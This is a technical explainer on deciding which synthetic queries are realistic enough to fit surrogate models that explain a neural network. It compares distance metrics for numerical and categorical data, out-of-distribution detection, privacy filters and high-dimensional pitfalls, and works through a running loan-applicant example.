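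The number of balls containing a chemical was more informative than whether any ball contained it. Errors tended to fall as this number rose, although some chemicals in only a few balls also had very small errors. An analyst fitting a surrogate could likewise give more weight to queries that fall in more balls.

*A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found no universally accepted way to define the domain. It covered models that predict disruption of thyroid hormones, and about 37% of them did not explicitly define one. *PROFIS*, a system for designing new molecules, uses the average similarity to the three nearest training molecules. It searches for molecules that a classifier labels with high confidence, so that confidence can't also serve as an independent check.

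### Scores for generated data

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measure whether generated images look real and whether they cover the full variety of real images. They use a network trained to classify photographs to turn each image into a list of numbers, treat that list as a point, and draw a ball around it that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images inside at least one real image's ball, and recall is the share of real images inside at least one generated image's ball. They used 50,000 images of each kind and chose k = 3 because larger values moved both scores towards 1 and smaller values moved them towards 0.

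Precision and recall separated the two qualities as intended. Restricting a face generator until it had no variety left gave high precision and zero recall. Newer work still uses these scores. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, applies them to generated cell data.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues discard the half of the balls with the largest radii when they score single images. Few generated images land in the large balls around isolated points, so those balls hardly affect an average over thousands of images, but they can make the score of an individual image very inaccurate. A query filter faces the same risk because it judges queries individually. In the bank example, discarding the larger balls would remove H's ball, and the filter would reject the 58-year-old.

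*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed that outliers can also distort the averages. In one test, real and generated points came from bell-shaped distributions in 64 dimensions. When the distributions were identical, precision was only 0.68. After the researchers added a single real outlier, precision rose as the generated points moved away from most of the real data towards the outlier.

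*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives a more extreme case. A generator that returns only the two training points farthest apart has a precision of 1. Its recall is practically 1, because each point's ball reaches the other point and the two balls together contain all the training data. In the bank example, a generator that returned only copies of A and G would get these scores.

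Naeem and colleagues propose two replacements. Density is the average number of real balls that contain each generated point, divided by k, so a point that only an outlier's ball contains adds little to the score. Coverage is the share of real points whose balls contain at least one generated point. With k = 1, the copies of A and G would cover only two of the eight applicants, or 25%.

Coverage also gives a principled way to choose k. If there are as many real points as generated ones, and both come from the same distribution, each of the points nearest to a real one is equally likely to be real or generated. The ball contains no generated point only if the k nearest points are all real, which happens with probability about 1/2^k in large samples. Expected coverage is therefore 1 − 1/2^k, whatever the distribution or the number of dimensions. Naeem and colleagues wanted it to exceed 95%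 for a perfect generator, so they chose k = 5, which gives 96.9%.

An analyst can use coverage to check whether a filter has removed all the queries near some real applicants. With ten accepted queries for every applicant, expected coverage for queries that follow the real distribution is about 1 − 1/11^k, or 91% for k = 1 and 99% for k = 2. Coverage can still be high when a small group has no nearby queries. If ten late starters among 1,000 applicants lose all their nearby queries, coverage falls by only one percentage point, so it helps to list the uncovered applicants individually.

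### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data once a network is in use. Sun and colleagues apply the k-th neighbour rule to the activity in the network's next-to-last layer. They set the threshold so that the rule accepts 95% of real test images, then measure the share of out-of-distribution images it also accepts.

For a network trained to group CIFAR-10 photographs of the same class closely together, the k-th neighbour rule accepted 11.1% of foreign images on average. The local outlier factor accepted 40.1% using the same features, so comparing densities locally was no advantage in this test. On ImageNet, the k-th neighbour rule accepted 38.5% of foreign images. A method that models each class as a bell-shaped distribution and measures the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the distribution's shape, accepted 63.2%.

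The k-th neighbour rule did not consistently beat Mahalanobis distance. With an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five foreign collections, though worse on average. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) used the k-th neighbour rule as a baseline, and its full title includes "Multi-Scale Mahalanobis Wins".

Results also depend on how much the test images differ from the training images. When Sun and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, the share accepted rose to 38.8%. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that tests on unrelated images are unrealistic and that outliers resembling the training data matter more. They train networks to recognise these using synthetic outliers placed between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the real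 data's distances, just beyond the cutoff of a 95% filter.

A surrogate's generator also often produces queries that differ only slightly from real data. For example, real applicants include people aged 22 and people with 14 years in work, but nobody who is both. Detection rates for photographs of unrelated objects therefore probably overstate how many of these queries a filter will catch.

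## Measuring distance across numbers and categories

All the distances in the bank example so far came from two numerical features on the same scale. A real loan application also includes housing status, occupation and the purpose of the loan, and usually has a few blanks. To filter queries for a network that uses such data, an analyst has to decide how large an age difference counts as much as the difference between renting and owning. This choice can determine whether a query is kept or rejected. Experiments offer little guidance on it, since the main comparison of generators, by Arzamasov and colleagues, included no categorical data.

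### Scaling numerical features

Raw units are a poor basis for distance. If the bank recorded income in euros, a difference of 100 euros would outweigh the 38 years between its youngest and oldest applicants. Analysts usually divide each difference by the feature's range or by its standard deviation σ:

- range scaling: |x − y|/(max − min)
- standard-deviation scaling: |x − y|/σ

The bank's scaled columns use the first method, with a fixed range of 40 years for both features.

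A range taken from the data depends on the two most extreme values, so one error can make it far too wide. Suppose a clerk typed H's age as 600. The age range would then run from 20 to 600 instead of 20 to 60, and scaled differences in age would almost vanish. The 24-year-old with 36 years in work would be only 0.07 from applicant G, who is 54. This query would still pass after recalibrating the filter, because the threshold, the seventh smallest leave-one-out distance, would be 0.20.

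In a large dataset, one outlier affects the standard deviation less than the range. With 1,000 applicants whose ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, one entry of 600 raises it to about 21. Wilson and Martinez (1997), in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, also mention leaving out the highest and lowest few percent of values before computing the range. Dividing by the interquartile range has a similar effect. Grané and Scielzo-Ortiz have built several outlier-resistant distances for mixed data into a Python package. Gower (1971), in *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, chose the range instead because he found it easier to calculate and thought a standard deviation meant little in a sample that mixes very different groups.

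Features can still contribute unequally to the distance after scaling. Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated samples of 500 values and computed the average distance between two values in a sample. After range scaling, this average was 0.49 for a feature with values bunched at both ends, 0.19 for a bell-shaped one and 0.09 for a strongly skewed one. Standard-deviation scaling brought the averages closer together, at 1.06, 1.13 and 0.77 respectively.

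Neither method takes account of how features vary together. Mahalanobis distance does:

D(q, x) = √((q − x)ᵀ S⁻¹ (q − x)),

where S is the covariance matrix of the training data. This is the same as rotating the data onto axes along which they are uncorrelated, dividing each new coordinate by its standard deviation, and taking the straight-line distance. Differences that follow the overall trend shrink, and differences that cut across it grow.

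Applicant E and the invented 30-year-old with 20 years in work are both 0.21 from applicant D in straight-line distance. In Mahalanobis distance, E is 0.56 from D and the invented applicant is 1.33 away. This gap is narrowed by H, whose late start weakens the correlation between age and years in work. If the analyst leaves out H, one of the eight records, when estimating S, E's distance falls to 0.52 and the invented applicant's rises nearly ninefold to 11.4.

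A covariance matrix also captures only linear relationships between features. If the hours of the day are encoded as evenly spaced points on a circle, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so Mahalanobis distance ranks queries in the same order as straight-line distance.

### Adding a categorical feature

The simplest way to compare two categorical values is to record whether they match. The common metrics differ in how much weight they give a mismatch and in how they combine mismatches with numerical differences.

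Gower's coefficient is a similarity. For cases i and j it is

S = Σ δₖsₖ / Σ δₖ,

where sₖ is the score for feature k, and δₖ is 1 if the two cases can be compared on that feature and 0 otherwise. A numerical feature scores 1 − |x − y|/range. A categorical one scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Gower distance, as most people now use the term, is 1 − S, the average difference per feature.

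Wilson and Martinez defined the Heterogeneous Euclidean-Overlap Metric (HEOM) as a baseline for their own proposals. It uses the same differences for each feature but takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature into one column per category, with a 1 in the applicant's category and 0 in the rest. Renting might be (1, 0, 0) and owning (0, 1, 0). These differ by 1 in two columns, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. Multiplying the columns by 1/√2 makes each squared difference ½, which reduces the distance to 1 and reproduces HEOM. Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026) compute HEOM this way in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, which lets them use standard software for finding neighbours.

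SMOTE-NC is a version of SMOTE for data with both numerical and categorical features. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) describes its penalty for a categorical mismatch as the median of the numerical features' standard deviations, computed within the class that needs more examples. A mismatch therefore counts about as much as a typical numerical difference. *SMOTE-ENC* (2021) objects that every categorical feature gets the same penalty, which depends entirely on the numerical features. If a dataset has no numerical features, the penalty is undefined and the algorithm fails.

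Wilson and Martinez's Heterogeneous Value Difference Metric (HVDM) instead treats two categories as close if they go with similar outcomes. For categories x and y, the cost of a mismatch is

√( Σ (P(c | x) − P(c | y))² ),

where the sum runs over the classes c and P(c | x) is the share of training cases with category x that belong to class c. If the bank approves 60% of renters and 65% of owners, the shares differ by 0.05 for approval and 0.05 for refusal, so the mismatch costs √0.005, or about 0.07. HVDM divides numerical differences by 4σ, because about 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of its mean.

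The square root in this formula is easy to omit. Wilson's *Erratum* (2000) corrected several related formulas that lacked it. Without the root, the mismatch would contribute 0.005.

### One pair of queries under six metrics

Suppose applicant D is a 36-year-old renter with 14 years in work. The generator produces a 40-year-old homeowner with 18 years in work, who differs from D by 0.1 on each numerical feature and in housing status, and a 54-year-old renter with 32 years in work, who differs from D by 0.45 on each numerical feature. The table gives their distances from D. The SMOTE-NC and HVDM distances use the standard deviations of the eight applicants, which are 0.34 for scaled age and 0.27 for scaled years.

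| Metric | Cost of the housing mismatch | 40-year-old owner | 54-year-old renter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gower | 1, before averaging | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| HEOM | 1 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| One-hot, unscaled | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.64 |
| One-hot, scaled by 1/√2 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| SMOTE-NC | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| HVDM | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.53 |

A threshold chosen for one metric is meaningless for another, so the analyst has to recalibrate τ after changing the metric. But calibration can't change which query is closer to D, which is the renter under the first four metrics and the owner under the last two. If D were the only training point nearby, a Gower filter with τ = 0.35 would keep the renter and reject the owner, while an HVDM filter with the same threshold would do the reverse. *UBL* (2016), the guide to an R package for resampling, leaves the choice of metric to the user and plots how SMOTE's output changes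 with it.

With HEOM, the test also changes abruptly at τ = 1. Below that value, a query passes only if it matches some recorded applicant on every categorical feature. This is strict, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and a bank with 1,000 applicants would have fewer than one per combination on average. Many real applicants would have no exact match on these features, so calibration on real data would raise τ above 1.

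The filter then becomes far too loose on numbers. The 24-year-old with 36 years in work is 0.60 from applicant E, so if this query also has E's housing status, it passes at any threshold of 0.61 or more. Setting separate limits for numerical and categorical features avoids the problem. For example, the analyst could require that a single training point be within 0.25 of the query on the numerical features and differ from it on at most one categorical feature.

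### Whose labels HVDM should use

HVDM needs a class for every training case. An analyst explaining a network can take this class from either the outcome recorded in the bank's files for each applicant or the network's own decision.

Using the network's decisions makes the filter depend on the model being explained. Suppose a faulty network ignores occupation, and its approval rates are about the same for every occupation. HVDM then gives occupation almost no weight, and the filter stops checking whether a query's occupation fits the rest of the application. If the bank retrains the network, the accepted queries change too, so the analyst can't tell how much of a change in the surrogate comes from the network and how much from the filter.

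The approval rates can also hide the network's use of a feature. Suppose the network approves younger renters and older owners and refuses everyone else, with equal numbers in all four groups. Half of renters and half of owners get approval, so HVDM sets the distance between renting and owning to zero, even though every decision depends on housing status.

Using recorded outcomes keeps the filter the same from one network to the next, but two categories with similar outcomes aren't necessarily interchangeable in a realistic application. If the bank has approved 40% of students and 40% of pensioners, HVDM treats the two categories as identical, so a 70-year-old student is as close to the data as a 70-year-old pensioner.

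HVDM's good results come from prediction tasks, where ignoring irrelevant features helps. Wilson and Martinez tested it in a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training case. On 35 datasets with categorical features, HVDM averaged 83.4% accuracy and HEOM 80.1%. Three artificial datasets account for about 70% of this gain, and on one of them accuracy rose from 54.7% to 97.5%. In statistical tests, HVDM was better on six datasets and HEOM on four. Spencer, Bates Prins and Beckom adapted a related metric by forming its classes from a continuous response, and it also improved on HEOM in an ecological assessment. None of these tests measured whether either metric can be used to identify unrealistic cases.

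A third option is to compare categories by how they relate to the other features. If 40% of renters and 10% of owners are students, the total variation distance between renting and owning, based on student status, is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. This seems the better choice for a filter because it depends only on the inputs and needs no labels. With several other features, the analyst has to combine many such values, and van de Velden and colleagues warn that different methods give different distances.

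### Balancing the two types

Categorical features tend to dominate Gower distance. If applicants are split evenly on a yes-or-no feature, two random applicants differ on it half the time, so it contributes 0.5 on average. A feature with five equally common categories contributes 0.8 on average, while a bell-shaped numerical feature contributes only about 0.19 in a sample of 500.

van de Velden and colleagues propose dividing each feature's difference by its average over all pairs of cases, then adding up the results. Every feature then contributes the same amount on average, whatever its type or scale. Among the bank's eight applicants, the average difference is 0.416 in scaled age and 0.323 in scaled years. If four of them rent and four own, 16 of the 28 pairs mismatch on housing, an average of 0.571. The distances from D become

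- 40-year-old owner: 0.1/0.416 + 0.1/0.323 + 1/0.571 = 2.30
- 54-year-old renter: 0.45/0.416 + 0.45/0.323 = 2.47

The owner is now slightly closer, although Gower distance put the renter closer using the same differences for each feature.

Equal influence is a sensible default when the analyst knows nothing else, and van de Velden and colleagues present it as a starting point for exploring data. But it can work poorly for features that hardly vary. If 1% of applicants have a previous bankruptcy, two random applicants differ on that feature only 2% of the time, so a mismatch adds about 50 to the distance. A mismatch on an evenly split feature adds only 2. A filter with these weights would accept an applicant with a previous bankruptcy only if it was close to another such applicant, and there may be very few of those.

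### Ordered, missing and rare values

Some categories have an order. If the bank records education at four levels, HEOM sets the distance between any two different levels to 1, so school is as far from college as from a doctorate. Numbering the levels 0 to 3 and applying range scaling reduces the distance between adjacent levels to 1/3. This assumes that the steps are equal, which is usually less wrong than ignoring the order. Yavo and colleagues treat ordered codes as plain categories, including six monthly repayment statuses in a dataset of credit card clients, so being one month late is as far from being two months late as from paying on time.

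Gower and HEOM treat missing values in opposite ways. Gower leaves a missing feature out of the average. Suppose the bank has a record of a 24-year-old renter with the years in work left blank. A synthetic 24-year-old renter with 36 years in work matches this record on every feature that can be compared, so the Gower distance is zero and the filter accepts the query. The more values a record is missing, the more queries the filter accepts as close to it.

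HEOM and HVDM count a missing value as a difference of 1, so an incomplete record is at least 1 away from every query, even an exact copy of itself. A filter with a threshold below 1 effectively ignores that record. A Gower filter should therefore require a minimum number of comparable features, and a HEOM filter needs a way to fill in or compare blanks if many records have them. If the network accepts blanks as inputs, the analyst can treat "blank" as its own category, as Wilson and Martinez do in one of their other metrics.

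Rare categories make HVDM unreliable. If only three applicants live with their parents and the bank refused all three, the estimated approval rate is zero and the distance from renters is 0.85. Yet if the true approval rate were 60%, all three would still be refused about 6% of the time. For a category that never occurs in the training data, the formula divides zero by zero. Wilson and Martinez set all the shares to 0, which makes the distance between the new category and owners 0.74. They mention equal shares as an alternative, which would make it 0.21. A filter doesn't need either convention because it can reject categories that are absent from the training data.

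A common shortcut is to one-hot encode the categories and then divide every column by its standard deviation, but this puts rare categories very far from the others. Suppose 40% of applicants rent, 58% own and 2% live with their parents. The distance between renting and owning is then 2.9, while the distance between renting and living with parents is 7.4, the same as a difference of 7.4 standard deviations in age.

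### Impossible combinations

Most of these metrics compare two cases one feature at a time and add up the results, so they don't detect when values that are each common form an impossible combination. Suppose the bank uses twelve features and the generator copies a real applicant who has worked for 14 years, changing only the employment status from "employed" to "never employed". The Gower distance to the original is 1/12, or about 0.083, which most calibrated thresholds would accept.

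This gets worse as two applicants match on more features. The 40-year-old owner is 0.40 from D when the form has three features. If it also has 20 yes-or-no questions about rare events, such as bankruptcy, and both applicants answer no to all of them, the distance falls to 1.2/23, or 0.05. Gower anticipated part of this problem. With his coefficient, the analyst can treat a feature as present or absent and ignore cases where both applicants lack it, which would keep the distance at 0.40.

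HEOM assigns a distance of 1 to the change to "never employed", and a strict threshold would reject it. But it assigns the same distance to a change from "employed" to "self-employed", which is possible. If everything else is equal, the filter can't reject the first change and keep the second.

Explicit constraints are the most direct remedy. The analyst writes down rules such as "if never employed, then years in work = 0" and "age − years in work ≥ 16", and discards any query that breaks one. These checks take little compute, so they can run before the distance calculation, and they still work where the data are sparse. However, somebody has to think of each rule, and every rule has to allow for the network's real inputs. If the bank's own files contain people who ticked "never employed" and entered 14 years, the network will receive more records like these, and the first rule would wrongly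 discard queries that resemble them.

An analyst might try to find the rules automatically by listing the pairs of categories that never occur together. This can work well for common categories. If two categories each cover 30% of 1,000 applicants, about 90 people should have both if the features are unrelated, so finding none is strong evidence of a conflict. But absence is weak evidence for a rare combination, because one that applies to one person in 1,000 will be missing from a table of 1,000 rows about 37% of the time.

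Hassantabar, Terway and Jha (2020), in *TUTOR*, learn the check from the data instead. TUTOR generates synthetic tables for training neural networks on small datasets, and it screens them with what they call semantic integrity classifiers:

1. For each categorical feature, train a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) to predict the category from the numerical features, using real data only.
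2. For each synthetic sample, predict the category from the sample's own numerical values.
3. Discard the sample if the prediction differs from the category it has.

They give the example of a patient with a blood glucose level of 120 mg/dL and a diagnosis of diabetes, which they regard as incompatible, but a diabetic who takes medication could easily have that reading. The classifier learns which category is most likely, but a less likely one can still occur.

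This makes the filter strict. If 70% of applicants of a given age and working life own their homes, the forest will usually predict "owns" for all of them, so TUTOR discards every synthetic renter in that group, although 30% of the real applicants in it rent. More samples are lost as the number of features grows. If each of twelve classifiers is right for 90% of real applicants and their errors are independent, only 28% of real applicants would pass all twelve. A less strict version would discard a sample only if the forest gives its category a very low probability, such as 1%.

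TUTOR's classifiers also take only numerical features as input, so they can't detect a clash between two categories, such as "never employed" and "occupation: nurse". Adding the other categorical features as inputs would fix that. Hassantabar and colleagues report that the whole system raised accuracy by an average of 3.4% over ordinary networks on nine datasets, but this figure doesn't isolate the integrity check's contribution.

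### Rejecting samples for being too close

Privacy researchers use the same distances to reject synthetic samples that are too close to the real data, rather than too far from it. A hospital or bank may publish synthetic records in place of real ones, and a synthetic record that nearly copies a real person's record could reveal that person's data. Privacy researchers call the nearest-neighbour distance the "distance to closest record", and a small value suggests a privacy risk.

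The method that Yavo and colleagues published in February 2026 works in this way:

1. Encode the real records so that straight-line distance equals HEOM.
2. Give each real record a radius equal to its distance from the nearest other real record.
3. Call a synthetic record unsafe if it falls inside the radius of any real record.
4. If the share of unsafe records is at or above a chosen limit, replace the worst one with a new draw that is safe, and repeat until the share falls below the limit or no replacement helps.

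The limit in step 4 is a share of records, not a distance. A limit of 0.2 allows almost a fifth of the records to be unsafe.

Yavo and colleagues applied this to two neural generators on three datasets of 30,000 to 70,000 records each, covering credit card clients, heart patients and census incomes. They combined it with a step that restores missing categories. With limits of about 0.2 to 0.35, category frequencies in the synthetic data matched the real ones up to 36% better on a standard measure. Classifiers trained on the filtered data performed within about one percentage point of those trained on unfiltered synthetic data. Very low limits pushed records into the sparse tails of the data and often worsened the match. Distance-based measures of privacy improved, but attempts to infer a person's hidden attributes succeeded about as often as before. They note that the method offers no formal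 privacy guarantee.

The balls in step 2 are the same as those of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues with k = 1, with the verdict reversed. In the bank's data, using only the two numerical features, the 40-year-old with 16 years in work is unsafe, because D and E are both well within range. The 24-year-old with 36 years in work is safe. Of the 38 invented pairs that imply starting work at 16 or later, 33 are unsafe, compared with only one of the 18 early starters. (A tie with the radius counts as safe.)

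Even perfect synthetic data would often fail this test. Suppose a new applicant comes from the same population as N recorded ones. For any recorded applicant, the new one is as likely as each of the other N − 1 to be the nearest, so it has a 1/N chance of falling inside that applicant's radius. Across all N records, the new applicant therefore falls inside one radius on average. This is why the method must allow a share of unsafe records, and why a very low limit on that share pushes the synthetic data away from the real data.

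Someone fitting a surrogate usually has no reason to avoid queries close to the training data, since they are the most realistic ones. But privacy matters if the analyst plans to publish the queries, or if another company runs the network and stores everything it receives. The analyst could then require the nearest-neighbour distance to satisfy ℓ ≤ δ(q) ≤ τ, and would also have to stop using the real records as queries.

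If the analyst takes the lower limit from Yavo's radii and keeps τ = 0.25, only 12 of the bank's 56 invented pairs pass, and eight of those are early starters. The radii remove the middle of the accepted region and leave its outer edge, where unrealistic queries are most common. A small fixed limit of ℓ = 0.05, or two years in one feature, still excludes near copies and keeps all 42 pairs that pass at τ = 0.25. Nine of those 42 are early starters.

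## Images, text and other high-dimensional inputs

A small photograph has thousands of features, one for each pixel or colour value, and the distance between points is much less informative in a space with that many dimensions. A short calculation with two random points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 shows why.

1. In any one feature, the squared difference between the points averages 1/6, with a variance of 7/180.
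2. Over d independent features, the squared distance therefore averages d/6, with a variance of 7d/180.
3. The distance itself is about √(d/6). Its standard deviation is about √(7d/180) divided by 2√(d/6), which is √(7/120), or 0.24. The d cancels out.

| Features | Mean distance | Spread | Spread as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 100 | 4.08 | 0.24 | 6% |
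| 1,000 | 12.91 | 0.24 | 1.9% |

With 1,000 features, nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart, which makes a mistake in a single feature hard to detect from distance. If one value in a query is wrong by the feature's whole range, the query's distance from a training point rises from about 12.91 to at most 12.95, an increase of a sixth of the ordinary spread in distances. With two features, the same mistake would put the query at least 1 away from the training point, about twice the mean distance.

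### Nearest and farthest neighbours

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a more general result that doesn't need independent features. If the variance of the distance, relative to its squared mean, goes to zero as features are added, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest goes to 1. They also measured how quickly this happens with a million uniformly scattered points. With one feature, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from a query as the nearest. With ten features, that ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and with 20 it was only four. In one test, the ratio fell almost exactly as it did for independent features, even though every feature was correlated with every other.

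In high dimensions, some points also become neighbours of unusually many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call this hubness and measure it by counting how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. The count averages k, since every point has k neighbours, but Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009) had shown that its distribution becomes very skewed as the dimension rises. A few hubs appear on many lists, which leaves other points on few or none. In a query filter, a large share of the accepted queries could pass because of a handful of training points, so an error in one of those records would do more damage than usual.

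Points near the middle of the data tend to be hubs. In the 1,000-dimensional cube, the centre is about 9.1 from a typical data point, while two data points are about 12.9 apart. In any dataset with finite variance, the average squared distance from the mean to a data point is half the average squared distance between two data points. The mean of a set of photographs is a grey blur that no camera would produce. But if the distance from a real photograph to its nearest neighbour is typically more than about 0.71 times the root-mean-square distance between pairs, the blur will be closer to the training data than real photographs are, and a threshold loose enough to accept them will also accept the blur.

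### When the data have few real dimensions

Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger, in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, argue that the case against nearest-neighbour search rests on over-restrictive assumptions and that such searches are generally meaningful. Real data often form clusters, and a point in a cluster has neighbours much closer than the rest of the data. Beyer and colleagues had themselves noted a similar exception. When they placed points on a flat plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest behaved as it does in two dimensions.

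If the manifold hypothesis holds for a dataset, distances between its points may therefore still be useful. A filter also requires less of those distances than a nearest-neighbour search does. It only has to detect whether a query is farther from the training data than real inputs usually are, not identify the nearest training point. It can work even if all the bad queries are about equally far from every training point, as long as real inputs have close neighbours.

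High dimension can help a distance filter catch queries that are far from the data. Suppose the data lie on a plane in a space with 1,000 features, and a generator adds an error of 0.1, with random sign, to every feature. The total displacement is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2, which the filter would easily reject if real neighbours are 0.2 apart. But an error of 0.1 in a single feature moves the query by only 0.1, so the filter accepts it.

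It is hard to tell whether real data have so few dimensions. Beyer and colleagues tried to estimate the fractal dimension, one measure of how many dimensions data have, for two real datasets, but failed because almost every point fell in its own grid cell. The method worked on artificial data with a true dimension of 2, giving an estimate of 1.6. They also point out that a low fractal dimension can be misleading. The corners of a high-dimensional cube are separate points, so their fractal dimension is zero, but points drawn from them are among the worst cases for nearest-neighbour search.

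Checking the distances directly is more useful. Beyer and colleagues did this for about 13,500 images, each described by a colour histogram reduced to 64 numbers. For 15% of queries, at least half of the dataset was within three times the distance of the nearest neighbour. With the tenth neighbour as the reference, this was true for 50% of queries. An analyst could make the same comparison with held-out inputs before choosing a threshold. If the held-out inputs' nearest neighbours are nearly as far away as the average training point, a threshold on that distance will be of little use.

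### Why pixel distance misjudges images

Even where distances vary enough, pixel distance can be a poor measure of how natural an image looks. For example, a handwritten "1" might be a white stroke three pixels wide and 20 tall on a black background of 28 by 28 pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1, the distance between two such pictures is the square root of the number of pixels that differ.

| Change to the picture | Pixels changed | Distance from the original |
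|---|---|---|
| Ten scattered black pixels turned white | 10 | 3.2 |
| Stroke moved one pixel sideways | 40 | 6.3 |
| Stroke erased | 60 | 7.7 |
| Stroke moved two pixels sideways | 80 | 8.9 |

A person would call both of the moved strokes good 1s. If this were the only training image, a threshold of 5 would reject them and accept the speckled picture. A threshold of 9 would accept them, but it would also accept a blank square. More training data helps with the moved strokes, because some other writer has probably put a stroke in the new position. It doesn't help exclude the speckled picture, which will stay within 3.2 of the data however many digits the analyst collects.

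The same problem arises with text. A common way to represent a document numerically is to count how often each word appears. Shuffling the words of a sentence leaves every count unchanged, so the scrambled version is at distance zero from the original. A good paraphrase may be far from the original because the two share few words.

### Distance in a network's hidden features

Analysts can instead measure the distance between inputs using their activations in one of the network's hidden layers. A trained image network responds to shapes and textures more than to individual pixels, so an image with a moved stroke may stay close to the original. Sun and colleagues' detection rule measures distance in the next-to-last layer.

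Filtering queries by their distance in a hidden layer becomes circular if that layer belongs to the network being explained. Suppose the first layer of the bank's network has a single unit, which adds scaled age to scaled years in work. The impossible 24-year-old with 36 years in work gets 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00, and applicant E gets 1.05. The two are 0.60 apart in the original features but only 0.05 apart in the hidden layer, so a filter there accepts the query. A 40-year-old with 20 years in work also gets 1.00, so every later layer produces the same output for this applicant as for the impossible one.

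*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the information a layer loses using the null space of its weight matrix W, which is the set of changes v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a change to the layer's input h doesn't affect the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. A layer with fewer units than inputs always has nonzero changes of this kind, so it always loses some information about its input.

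Distance in the network's own features shows whether the network is in a familiar state, not whether the input is realistic. Accepting the 24-year-old is therefore defensible if the analyst only cares whether the network is extrapolating, because the network handles this query exactly as it handles a realistic one. But the surrogate receives the original features, so it may still use branches on impossible careers.

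A separate network trained on other data avoids the circularity but may not capture features that matter. For example, one trained on holiday photographs could easily fail to distinguish a real X-ray from a faulty one.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, use hidden features to weight queries instead of rejecting them. They object that a cutoff treats all the samples on one side of it alike, and that users would struggle to set it. Their method, which they apply to LIME and two other techniques that hide parts of an image, has these steps:

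1. Train a classifier on real images and take the features from its next-to-last layer.
2. For each altered image, compute the cosine similarity between its features and the weights of each class, and keep the highest value.
3. Rescale this value so that the unaltered image scores 1 and a completely greyed-out image scores 0. Anything beyond these limits also gets 1 or 0.
4. Multiply the explained network's probability for the class by this "inlier score".

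If the similarities are 0.9 for the original, 0.3 for the grey image and 0.6 for an altered one, the altered image scores 0.5. A predicted probability of 80% then counts as 40%.

The multiplication in step 4 is a drawback when fitting a surrogate, because an unrealistic image that the network classifies with high confidence can end up with the same value as a realistic one that it classifies with low confidence. Leaving the network's output unchanged and using the score as the sample's weight in the fit would avoid this. The score can also be too high, since any altered image that resembles a class more strongly than the original does gets the maximum score, even if it looks unnatural.

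### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the input from them. It is trained on real data, so it should rebuild realistic inputs well and others badly. The analyst uses the difference between input and output as a rough measure of distance from the manifold, and rejects queries where this difference is large.

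*Cascade Watchdog* (Amigo, Bui and colleagues, 2021) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, compressing each into 16 numbers, and tested it on 10,000 pictures of clothing. It failed to flag 653 of them. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated images close to the edge of the data, caught about 40% of those 653 when set to reject no digits. When allowed to reject 3% of digits, it caught 77% on average, and the results varied a good deal between training runs. The images that got past both networks tended to have angles, ovals and strokes like those of digits.

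Images of clothing are an easy test for a model of digits. A generator that makes synthetic queries for explanations produces damaged digits, which look much more like the training data than clothing does, so the model could miss a far larger share of them.

An autoencoder can also accurately reconstruct some inputs unlike any in its training data, so reconstruction error can miss them, and better training may not fix this. Suppose a very simple autoencoder for the bank stores only an applicant's position along the line where scaled age equals scaled years in work. A 100-year-old with 80 years in work is exactly on this line, so the error is zero, although nearest-neighbour distance would reject this applicant. Applicant H, who is real, has an error of 0.49, not much below the 0.57 of the 24-year-old with 36 years in work.

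### Density models

A density model estimates how probable each input is, and the analyst rejects queries whose estimate falls below a cutoff. In high dimensions, the most probable point may look nothing like the data. Suppose the data follow a bell curve in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The density is highest at the centre, but nearly all the data lie about 31.6 (the square root of 1,000) away from it, where the density is lower by a factor of around e^500. The data are concentrated at that distance because there is so much more volume there than near the centre.

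A density cutoff that accepts 95% of real inputs therefore accepts the centre too, which for photographs is again the grey blur, even though the density model is exactly right. Adding an upper cutoff would exclude the blur, because its density is far higher than that of any real input. Using both cutoffs to test whether a query's density is typical is a better criterion, but very different inputs can share the same density.

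### Generating plausible inputs

When a filter would reject nearly every draw, learning a better generator makes sense. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder trained so that its compressed numbers roughly follow a bell curve. Drawing new numbers from the curve and decoding them gives new inputs. *Interpreting decision boundaries of deep neural networks* (2019), a master's thesis from Stellenbosch University, uses a VAE to enlarge the training set and has the network label the new inputs. It then fits a soft decision tree, in which each test sends an input down both branches with different weights. TREPAN also has the network label generated inputs, but it uses a different generator and type of tree.

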